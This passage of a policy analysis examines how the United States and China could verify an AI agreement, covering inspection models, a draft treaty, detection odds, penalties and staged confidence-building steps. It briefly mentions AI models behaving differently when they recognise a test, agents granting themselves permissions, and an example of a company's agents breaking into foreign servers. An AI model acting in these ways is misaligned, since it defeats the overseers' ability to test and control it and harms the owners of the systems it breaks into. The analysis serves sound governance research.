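| An international agency with mixed staff | Good at declared sites, slower at suspected ones | Fairly high worldwide, but both powers would want their own evidence | Moderate, and depends on whom the staff really work for |
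| Inspectors from third countries | Perhaps more, since the host fears them less | Depends on finding countries that neither power can push around | Lower, though these countries also have spies and AI companies |
| Paired national inspectors under a joint agency | Routine, under the same rules for both | High in both states, because each side's own people do the inspecting | High, but the agency controls the equipment and the reports |

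The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly under their missile treaties. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes this from the work of the IAEA, which checks what states do with civilian nuclear material at home. Proposals for AI often mix the two. The difference would matter if inspectors found a violation, because an international agency's report carries weight with countries that trust neither rival, while an American finding against China might convince mainly America's allies.

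Belfield proposes an agency that would supervise national regulators, with trial inspections of data centres as the last of five phases. Only countries whose regulators the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Most governments would find that a strong incentive, but the United States would have to reverse its export policy before it could offer China the same access.

Saudi officials led the search of the Yinhe, which is a small precedent for using inspectors from a third country. A suitable country is hard to find for AI. The Netherlands and South Korea have the expertise, but their companies sell to the chip industry that their inspectors would examine, and both have close ties to the United States. A small neutral state would need time to train specialists, and either power could pressure its government.

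### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were once nuclear rivals. In the mid-1980s their presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, agreed to open their programmes to each other, and in 1991 the two countries founded a joint agency, ABACC, to check that all their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. According to ABACC, Brazilians inspect Argentine facilities and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones.

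*Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The agency has about 50 designated inspectors from each country, who are not permanent staff. Before a visit, they collect instruments and metal seals from the agency. On site, with the operator present, they compare records with reports, count and weigh items, take samples and check the seals. Their report must list any discrepancy they could not resolve. The agency's permanent technical staff then re-evaluate the results and notify the national authority. An unresolved discrepancy may become an "anomaly", which goes to a commission that informs the country concerned. A country that has broken the agreement must put things right.

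ABACC carried out about 167 inspections and visits at 76 facilities in 2023. These took 874 inspector-days, including travel and preparation, or about five inspector-days each. The exchange was also fairly even in 2009, when Brazilians made 58 visits to Argentina and Argentines made 60 to Brazil, according to the news agency IPS. ABACC's Argentine secretary told IPS that the arrangement could help the two Koreas, or India and Pakistan.

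IAEA inspectors usually work alongside ABACC's, but each agency must reach its own conclusions. This protects other countries in case Argentina and Brazil overlook each other's violations. An American-Chinese inspectorate would need a similar outside check, because the two leading AI powers might both find it convenient to ignore a breach.

The main reason for caution is that Argentina and Brazil had decided to give up the option of nuclear weapons before they set up the system, so inspectors were confirming a choice already made. The United States and China both intend to keep building frontier AI, so their inspectors would be looking for the point at which permitted work became forbidden. Crossed inspections would also put American officials inside Chinese data centres, just as direct inspection would. But if the inspection agency issued the equipment itself and took it back afterwards,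 as ABACC does, it would be harder for either state to hide an antenna in it.

### The draft agreement of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines several of these arrangements. Neither government has endorsed it. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would supervise a technical body with its own director-general. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Both states would also run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give them everything it received, unfiltered. This would help each state trust the results, but China would also receive whatever the technical body learned about American data centres.

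The draft covers every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be enough to count. Each state would register its clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Monitoring would be continuous, but sensitive sites, such as military ones, would have fewer foreign visits and more automatic equipment.

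Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. For those between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only permitted techniques. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop a run of that size in Texas, and an American could do the same in Guizhou.

Suppose Washington suspected an undeclared cluster in Guizhou:

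1. It would notify Beijing, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation did not satisfy Washington, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection.
3. If the council agreed, China would have to open the site within 24 hours. Officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. A team that both China and the United States had approved would carry out the inspection. No country would have to accept more than 20 a year.

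Requiring both sides to approve the team might favour people from third countries. But the council works by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own site or a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. This is much weaker than the test-ban treaty, under which 30 votes out of 51 can approve an inspection even if the suspected country objects.

The draft would still let one state act alone on "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. That state could begin with sanctions and escalate to sabotaging computers, seizing chips or attacking a data centre, with force as a last resort. But the draft would give one superpower few ways to find out the truth against the other's will.

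Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, since governments would centralise computing and track researchers. They also accept the leaks and the loss of the American lead. They consider all this better than racing towards a technology that they think could kill everyone, but they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They chose to let existing chips stay in use, although a state that already has chips could break out of the agreement much faster than one that had to build them first.

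### How much certainty is enough?

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical measurements. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, so both went on testing underground without inspections.

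When the Senate considered the 1987 missile treaty, Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, argued that verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit, even if smaller violations went undetected. The IAEA uses a similar standard. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is eight kilograms for plutonium. If the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect the loss within a month.

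Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to choose both numbers. If the rule forbade secret runs of 10²⁶ operations, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would hardly matter today because it would need years to finish one, but a cluster of 10,000 would matter a great deal.

NIPP, an American think tank, published a broader objection in July 2026. It argued that arms control counts and limits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and the two countries are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could cap a country's AI as a whole, but it is a weaker objection to a rule on individual training runs, which use large numbers of chips in known places.

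Panda and McKeon warn against basing the standard on the worst case. They admit that governments find this difficult when the stakes are high, and that American planners never fully stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about a rival's abilities can also lead to harmful decisions. In the test-ban debates, for example, opponents of a ban correctly pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Daley notes that judgments about whether a state could do this secretly depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and that opponents could choose the assumptions most helpful to a cheat.

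He also describes how this could become a loop. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt. Politicians at home cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

The best reply to Panda and McKeon is that the worst case for AI may be much worse than a few secret nuclear tests. Scher and colleagues believe that a single project to build superintelligence, anywhere, could be fatal. Someone who accepts this will want near-certainty. But a government that rejects an imperfect agreement is left with a rival under no limits and no inspection, as happened with underground testing. The useful comparison is therefore between the doubt that would remain under an agreement and the doubt that exists without one.

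### The odds of catching a cheat

Suppose China declares 40 sites, one is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 10 chosen at random each year. They have a 25 per cent chance of visiting the site that is breaking the rules in any one year. If all 40 sites can be chosen again each year, the chance of visiting it at least once in three years is about 58 per cent (1 − 0.75³).

Inspectors may also visit the guilty site and miss the violation. If they detect it 80 per cent of the time, their chance of catching it falls to 20 per cent a year (0.25 × 0.8) and about 49 per cent over three years. They could raise the chance of a visit by working through the list without repeats, which would take them to 30 of the 40 sites in three years. But the operators of a site that had just been inspected would then know that inspectors would not return until they had finished the list.

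More visits would help. ABACC made just over two per facility in 2023. If inspectors visited all 40 sites twice a year, they would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.2²) of catching the violation, provided that missing it on one visit did not make them more likely to miss it on the next. At about five inspector-days per visit, as at ABACC, the 80 visits would take about 420 inspector-days. Even if a data centre needed ten times as much work, about 20 full-time inspectors could do it. The host's reluctance to admit inspectors is therefore a bigger obstacle than the cost of hiring them.

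States can also combine methods. Three independent methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation will together catch it 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³). But methods are rarely that independent. A state could evade network taps, power sensors and visits at declared sites, for example, by moving the work to a secret site. If that had a 40 per cent chance of defeating all three, the combined figure would fall to 52.5 per cent (0.6 × 0.875), little better than one method alone. A fourth method of a different kind, such as tracing chips from the factory, would probably add more than a better sensor.

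Inspectors can also raise false alarms. If they did so on 5 per cent of visits to honest sites, an honest country inspected ten times a year would face at least one false alarm in about 40 per cent of years. If cheating were taking place at one site in 40, only about 29 per cent of alarms would be real. A government that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would therefore usually be wrong, which is a good argument for the draft's five days of clarification.

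### Is there time to respond?

These odds assume that the violation lasts all year or leaves traces for inspectors to find. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If inspectors visited a quarter of the sites once each, on random days, their chance of being there during the run would be about 2 per cent (0.25 × 29/365). They might find evidence in the records later, but Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after it ends provides information, "not a warning". By then the model would exist, and the developer could have copied it.

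Monitoring at declared sites would therefore have to be continuous. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, reaches the same conclusion in its proposal for an AI treaty organisation. Inspectors would visit when the monitoring showed something odd. If the sensors worked, inspectors might learn of a forbidden run within hours and have most of the 29 days left.

Inspectors get less help from a hidden site. With 10,000 secret H100s, the training run would take 290 days today. If the two governments needed 60 days to confirm a suspicion and respond, inspectors would have 230 days to find the site, which seems feasible. Once better training methods had cut the run to 48 days, perhaps within a year, the response would come too late even if inspectors found the site on the first day.

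The draft agreement's procedure is faster, but it still takes about a week if China uses all the time allowed. At the same speeds, 10,000 chips would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three days. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they thought dangerous, so a breach would not yet be a disaster. However, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips could perform more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that week.

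The value of a late response depends on how much a lead is worth. If the United States discovered a Chinese training run halfway through, it could start its own and finish perhaps a few weeks behind. Daley thinks such a warning is attractive to both sides as long as neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If either does, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring. Faster progress makes the bargain more fragile. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a month's head start is now worth about what two months used to be.

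### When neither side can punish the other

Detection deters a state only if the state loses something when it is caught. Suppose a state that cheats gains nothing if inspectors catch it. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain from undetected cheating for cheating to leave the state worse off on average. With an 87.5 per cent chance, a penalty of just over one-seventh of that gain would be enough. Good inspections can therefore make up for weak punishments, which matters because the United States and China can do little to punish each other.

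An agency could report a violation to the UN Security Council, but both states could veto any action there. Force is even less promising. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into giving up its programme had not succeeded by November, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Iran has no nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on a data centre in Guizhou or Virginia would risk nuclear war. Sanctions are more credible, but Washington has already used up much of its leverage over chips.

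The superpowers faced this problem during the Cold War. In 1983, American intelligence found an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Washington could not force Moscow to remove it but kept raising it in arms-control talks, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Persistence failed with the 1987 missile treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, Russia denied it, and Washington left the treaty in 2019. Both disputes took five or six years, which is far too long for an AI agreement.

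Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or suspended market access. For the United States and China, these might begin with continuous monitoring at the site in question and a temporary halt to its work. If the accused state refused, the other could suspend a matching part of its own obligations, for example by starting one training run of the same size. Neither step would require a vote that the accused could block or an attack on a nuclear power.

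If one state broke the agreement, the other could remove its advantage by doing the same, but only if it acted quickly. Both would therefore want to keep chips, data and staff ready to restart training, and each side's inspectors would have to tell the other's preparations from the early stages of cheating. If either state did restart, the other would match it, and both would be training the models the agreement was supposed to hold back.

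## Must verification be settled before the two states found an agency together?

By early December 2026, neither government had announced a plan for a joint AI agency. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Analysts in both countries already disagree about what should come first. Some want the two states to agree on checks before founding an agency, others would found the agency first and develop the checks within it, and others would do without both for now.

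### Restraint without checks

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that holding back is rational for a state only if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state values an unrestrained race at 0, mutual restraint at 2, and holding back alone at −8. If q is the probability that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 2q − 8(1 − q), which is above zero only if q is more than 80 per cent. An agency that only hosted meetings would not bring either government near that level of confidence.

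Checks would raise q. They would also give early warning, which would reduce the loss from trusting a cheat. If that loss fell from 8 to 2, the state would need to be only 50 per cent sure. The example favours an agreement because it assumes that a state gains nothing by racing alone. If racing alone were worth as much as mutual restraint, no amount of confidence would make restraint the better choice, and the agreement would need penalties.

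The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, concludes that verification technology urgently needs to be built, because rivals cannot agree on red lines for bioweapons or hacking without it. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) makes verification central for the same reason.

This is a good argument against promising restraint too early, but a weaker one against founding an agency, because an agency can start with duties that do a state little harm even if its rival neglects them, such as warning the other side about a runaway AI agent. The nonprofit also oversimplifies history by crediting nuclear non-proliferation largely to verification technology. The IAEA opened several years before it had any inspection rules.

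### Could inspection grow after the founding?

The IAEA opened in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, which covered only small reactors. It extended them to large reactors in 1964. In the 1970s, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it began checking all the nuclear material of states without nuclear weapons. It drew up the protocol for visiting undeclared places in 1997.

Belfield proposes a similar path for AI. The agency would grow out of the first government tests of frontier models and the network of AI safety institutes. Governments would then work out safeguards at their AI summits, begin to monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. The agency would also share the benefits of the technology, as the IAEA does. Starting early would give the two states trained staff and a place to test equipment, which they will need whatever they eventually agree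 on.

But the IAEA's founders did not have to inspect each other. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged from the beginning, and the agency mainly inspected countries that both wanted to keep from getting the bomb. An AI agency founded by the United States and China would have to inspect its own founders. It could start with a danger that comes from neither of them, the spread of powerful models to "non-state actors", which Bessent said in May the talks would aim to stop. Many other governments would then see the agency as two powers policing everyone else.

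The IAEA also had time to write its first rules. If training efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take less than 10²³ in four years, a roughly 1,300-fold drop (6⁴). If an AI agency took as long as the IAEA did, its first rules might cover the wrong computers. Belfield's plan assumes that progress depends mainly on ever larger amounts of computing, and Belfield concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms changed that. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's models suggest that better algorithms have already changed it, at least partly.

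States also joined the older agencies for the benefits of membership. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA supports members' peaceful use of nuclear energy and the OPCW supports their peaceful use of chemistry. From an AI agency, China would most want advanced chips, which Washington is restricting. It would gain less from access to American software because it has good open-weight models of its own.

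### Safety at home, in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that each country should make its own AI safer because that protects its own security, "regardless of what the other does". The paper sets aside both the agency and the mutual checks. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present. The two countries would meet to exchange warnings and testing methods, and to learn what the other is doing, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it takes none.

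Sheehan would share a safety technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Sheehan also thinks that officials can often tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. That seems right if both sides send technical experts. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States did so for the 2024 Geneva talks, but China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. A well-briefed delegation could also sound serious about risks that its country's companies were ignoring.

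MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, are stricter than Sheehan. They would let the dialogue grow into a global forum, but a "rigidly non-regulatory" one, and they want red lines on the agenda only after slowly building confidence. They reject the more ambitious aim of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

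Parallel action makes most sense for dangers that would harm a country's own people or systems first. A Chinese company that loses control of an agent will probably do its earliest damage on its own servers, so Beijing has reason to prevent this even without a promise from Washington. Parallel action does much less to slow the pace of development. A developer that learns a better safeguard from a rival may use it to release a more powerful model sooner, leaving the risk about the same. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, counts preventing such trades of safety for performance among the benefits of verification. Sheehan admits that the parallel approach "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They could do so only if engineers had already built and tested the checks, so even supporters of this approach have a reason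 to fund verification research now.

### Would better checks persuade the side that is behind?

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the terms of the deal. They hold that China will not agree to slow down if doing so leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. They are not habitual hawks, and in an earlier commentary, written after DeepSeek released its r1 model, they called collaboration a more rational American response than a race.

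Their premise is convincing. In the example with invented numbers, China might value a deal that kept it second at less than 0, in which case even perfect verification would not make the deal worth signing. Whether a deal would keep China second depends on the kind of limit it sets. American testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. A common speed limit would keep China about eight months behind for as long as it lasted, whereas a common ceiling on dangerous abilities would let China catch up and then stop both countries. Washington would prefer the speed limit and Beijing the ceiling. Inspectors could check a ceiling by testing models, but they would need evidence from inside the companies to check a speed limit.

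It is harder to say how well the threat would work. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis from 2 December, estimates, under two American policies, how much more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use.

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent American computing through approved channels | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
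| Strict enforcement against smuggling, rented computing and sales of H200 chips | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

Strict enforcement would therefore hurt China badly if its own chip factories did poorly, but much less if they did well. Beijing seems to be counting on them to do well. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they may buy with a licence.

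A threat also has to be conditional, like the penalties that led China to open its auditors' files and allow end-use checks. The November chip restrictions came with no conditions that China could meet. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington has kept chip controls out of its proposal for incident alerts. Sheehan thinks this separation is right, because a country that adopts safety measures as a half-hearted concession will not carry them out well.

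Pressure could also confirm Beijing's suspicions about safety talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). I think Goldstein and Salib are right that the terms of any limit on speed or ability come before the technique for verifying it. Pressing for incident notices or shared test methods, which do not lock in either country's rank, would probably do more harm than good.

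### Dong Ting: proof before trust

Some of the clearest arguments for starting on verification right away come from China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, disputes the common advice to rebuild trust before cooperating: "The logic is sound, but the order is wrong." Without waiting for trust, the Cold War powers used seismic monitoring, satellite pictures and on-site inspection so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions.

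George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the substance of the talks "will come only after mutual trust is built", a view that Dong rejects.

Dong wants models tested before release for their most troubling abilities, including writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people. After release, systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Mathematical proofs could sometimes settle whether code written by a model behaves as claimed, and developers could use cryptography to show an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would decide together which abilities to test and what evidence a developer must produce before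 release.

The same article sharply criticises American standards. Dong objects that US institutions write most of the rules for judging US firms' products, that outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer assessed its own product, and that access to a model such as Mythos depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. She also argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect some firms and give export controls "a respectable name".

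Part of this criticism is fair, as the limits on access to Mythos and the commerce secretary's presentation of the DeepSeek tests show. But a standard can serve its author's interests and still measure a real danger, as Dong accepts when she calls the risks genuine. In her article, she does not apply the same criticism to China's standard, which tests chatbots for political content. She does acknowledge that, from Washington's perspective, a safety pledge without outside verification gives little reassurance "however sincere it may be".

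She also acknowledges that the two sides will keep arguing about where to put red lines and who supplies the test data, and that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Verification therefore has to be continuous, independent and "jointly designed". Joint design matters most for the order of events, because a system that American engineers finished before presenting it to Beijing would face the objection Dong makes to American standards, however well it worked.

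### Cai Cuihong's three principles

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks that the United States and China may both become less secure as each seeks security through a technological lead. According to AI Safety in China, her principle of reciprocity covers methods for testing models, incident reports, and ways to detect deepfakes and trace where content came from. Her other principles are a narrow scope and openness to the Global South, so that cooperation is not limited to a few technological powers.

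The principle of reciprocity rules out an agency that simply applies American tests to Chinese models. A narrow scope helps at first but causes trouble later, because Cai warns against treating cloud services as a security matter, and rented computing is one of the largest gaps in any count of chips. The principle of openness conflicts with having only two states found the agency. But the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected Chinese foreign policy think tank, contends that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to drive the world towards an effective framework. The two views are compatible if the two states start the agency and other countries can join on published terms.

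These are scholars' opinions, not government policy, but they show that a call for joint work on verification would have supporters in Beijing and Shanghai, as long as Chinese experts helped design the checks.

### The Safe AI Forum paper

Twelve Chinese and Western researchers did some of this joint work in a paper that the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published on 24 November 2026. Shih and colleagues want verification to help countries make shared commitments with more confidence that others are keeping them. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. Both presidents have endorsed the goal that "AI must remain under human control", for example, but no inspector could verify it. An inspector could check a more concrete claim, such as "No agent on these servers can give itself new permissions without a named employee's approval".

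They discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, an inspector checking the claim about permissions could question the employees and read their approvals (oversight), check cryptographic evidence that the recorded software was the software that ran (proof), or rely on equipment in the data centre that logs every change of permission (infrastructure). A cheat might evade one approach more easily than all three.

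The paper recommends preparing now for more capable systems that may call for more ambitious measures, and it examines how the two countries could do research and development that both trust. It does not propose a treaty or an agency. This supports Dong's sequence, in which the technical work goes ahead while the politics remain unsettled. The mixed authorship is useful because it prevents either government from dismissing the paper as the other side's design. Neither government has adopted the paper.

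Panda and McKeon, who come from nuclear policy, also urge specialists to prepare the technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely, because the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and an opening may not last long. They propose an expert verification exchange to bring together people with arms control experience and people who build the checks for AI.

### Five steps, and what each would cost

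The two states could take five steps, starting with measures that reveal little and moving to measures that reveal more. Only the first step has clear official support.

| Step | What each state would reveal | What each would gain | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | A failure of one of its own models | Time to respond, and less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Both governments have agreed to a channel, but have published no rules for it |
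| Matched declarations | Large sites, and a rough range for the computing behind each large model | A list that it can question | On paper only |
| Agreed model tests | Some of its test methods, and scores for its models | Results that mean the same in both countries | The US has spoken of exchanging testing practices; shared tests exist only on paper |
| Joint trial at a neutral data centre | Some of its engineers' skills and methods of attack | Measured error rates for the equipment | On paper only |
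| Limited visits | Layout, some staff and a confirmed count of chips | Its first evidence from inside a rival's site | On paper only |

Along with the incident channel, the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Suppose an American company's agents broke into servers in Hangzhou. Washington could notify Beijing whose agents they were, when they had started and whether anyone had stopped them. Washington would be somewhat embarrassed, but Beijing would be less likely to mistake the intrusion for an American attack, a confusion that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has warned about.

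Manoj Harjani pointed out to Lim and Kok that the proposal left out the private sector, even though the company would know about the break-in before either government did. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a plan from the American think tank IAPS, would include industry representatives in its working groups and add a joint review after each incident. The plan is modeled on the regular talks between the two armed forces about safety at sea. A review would be a small start on verification, because the state that sent the notice would have to answer questions about it.

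Officials could exchange their declarations on the same day, starting with the largest sites. If Beijing feared that even these declarations would help Washington enforce its chip controls, officials could begin instead by comparing the two countries' frameworks for managing AI risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that engagement on such non-technical subjects is less likely to speed up Chinese AI.

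Technical exchanges need more care, because RAND also thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter a great deal. A good test can show a developer how to build the ability it measures, so the two sides should begin with tests on open-weight models and leave out the best methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. Each side could write half the questions, which would partly answer Dong's worry about who supplies the data. Even companies in the same country find such exchanges hard. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, but earlier in 2026 they only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

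The joint trial would be the first step to produce evidence about the checks. Engineers from both countries could install taps, sensors and a recomputation room in a small data centre in, say, Singapore, running older chips and a model that anyone can download. They might run 2,000 permitted jobs and 200 forbidden ones that the two sides had tried to hide. If the equipment flagged none of the permitted jobs, both governments could be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.15 per cent (3/2,000). If it caught 190 of the 200 forbidden jobs, the detection rate would be 95 per cent, give or take three points. These figures would be somewhat optimistic, because each side would probably save its best methods of evasion for real use. Washington might have to relax its export rules to let American engineers take part.

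Visits should come after the trial, so that the visitors bring only equipment that the host's engineers have already taken apart. The host could choose the site for the first visit, and the visitors could pick later sites from the declared list. Both countries would probably have to change their laws before any visits.

### When an agency would become useful

Two government offices and a shared form would be enough for the notices, the declarations and the first model tests. But the joint trial needs somebody to own the equipment, hire the staff and publish the results. It would be sensible to found a small agency at that point, well before the two states had settled how to verify a limit on frontier AI.

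The founding text could say that no duty of restraint takes effect until a trial shows that the relevant check meets agreed rates of detection and false alarms. This would meet the objection that a joint agency without checks is only a forum, because neither state would have to restrain itself on the basis of a promise alone. But a government that disliked the limit could make sure that the trial never succeeded. A deadline would at least make the stalling visible. If the trial had produced no result after two years, for example, the agency would publish each side's unresolved objections and either state could leave.

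The arrangement would also be slow, and it would not limit what either country could train during those two years. The two governments could shorten the delay by starting the trial now through universities and companies, without waiting for an agency to run it.
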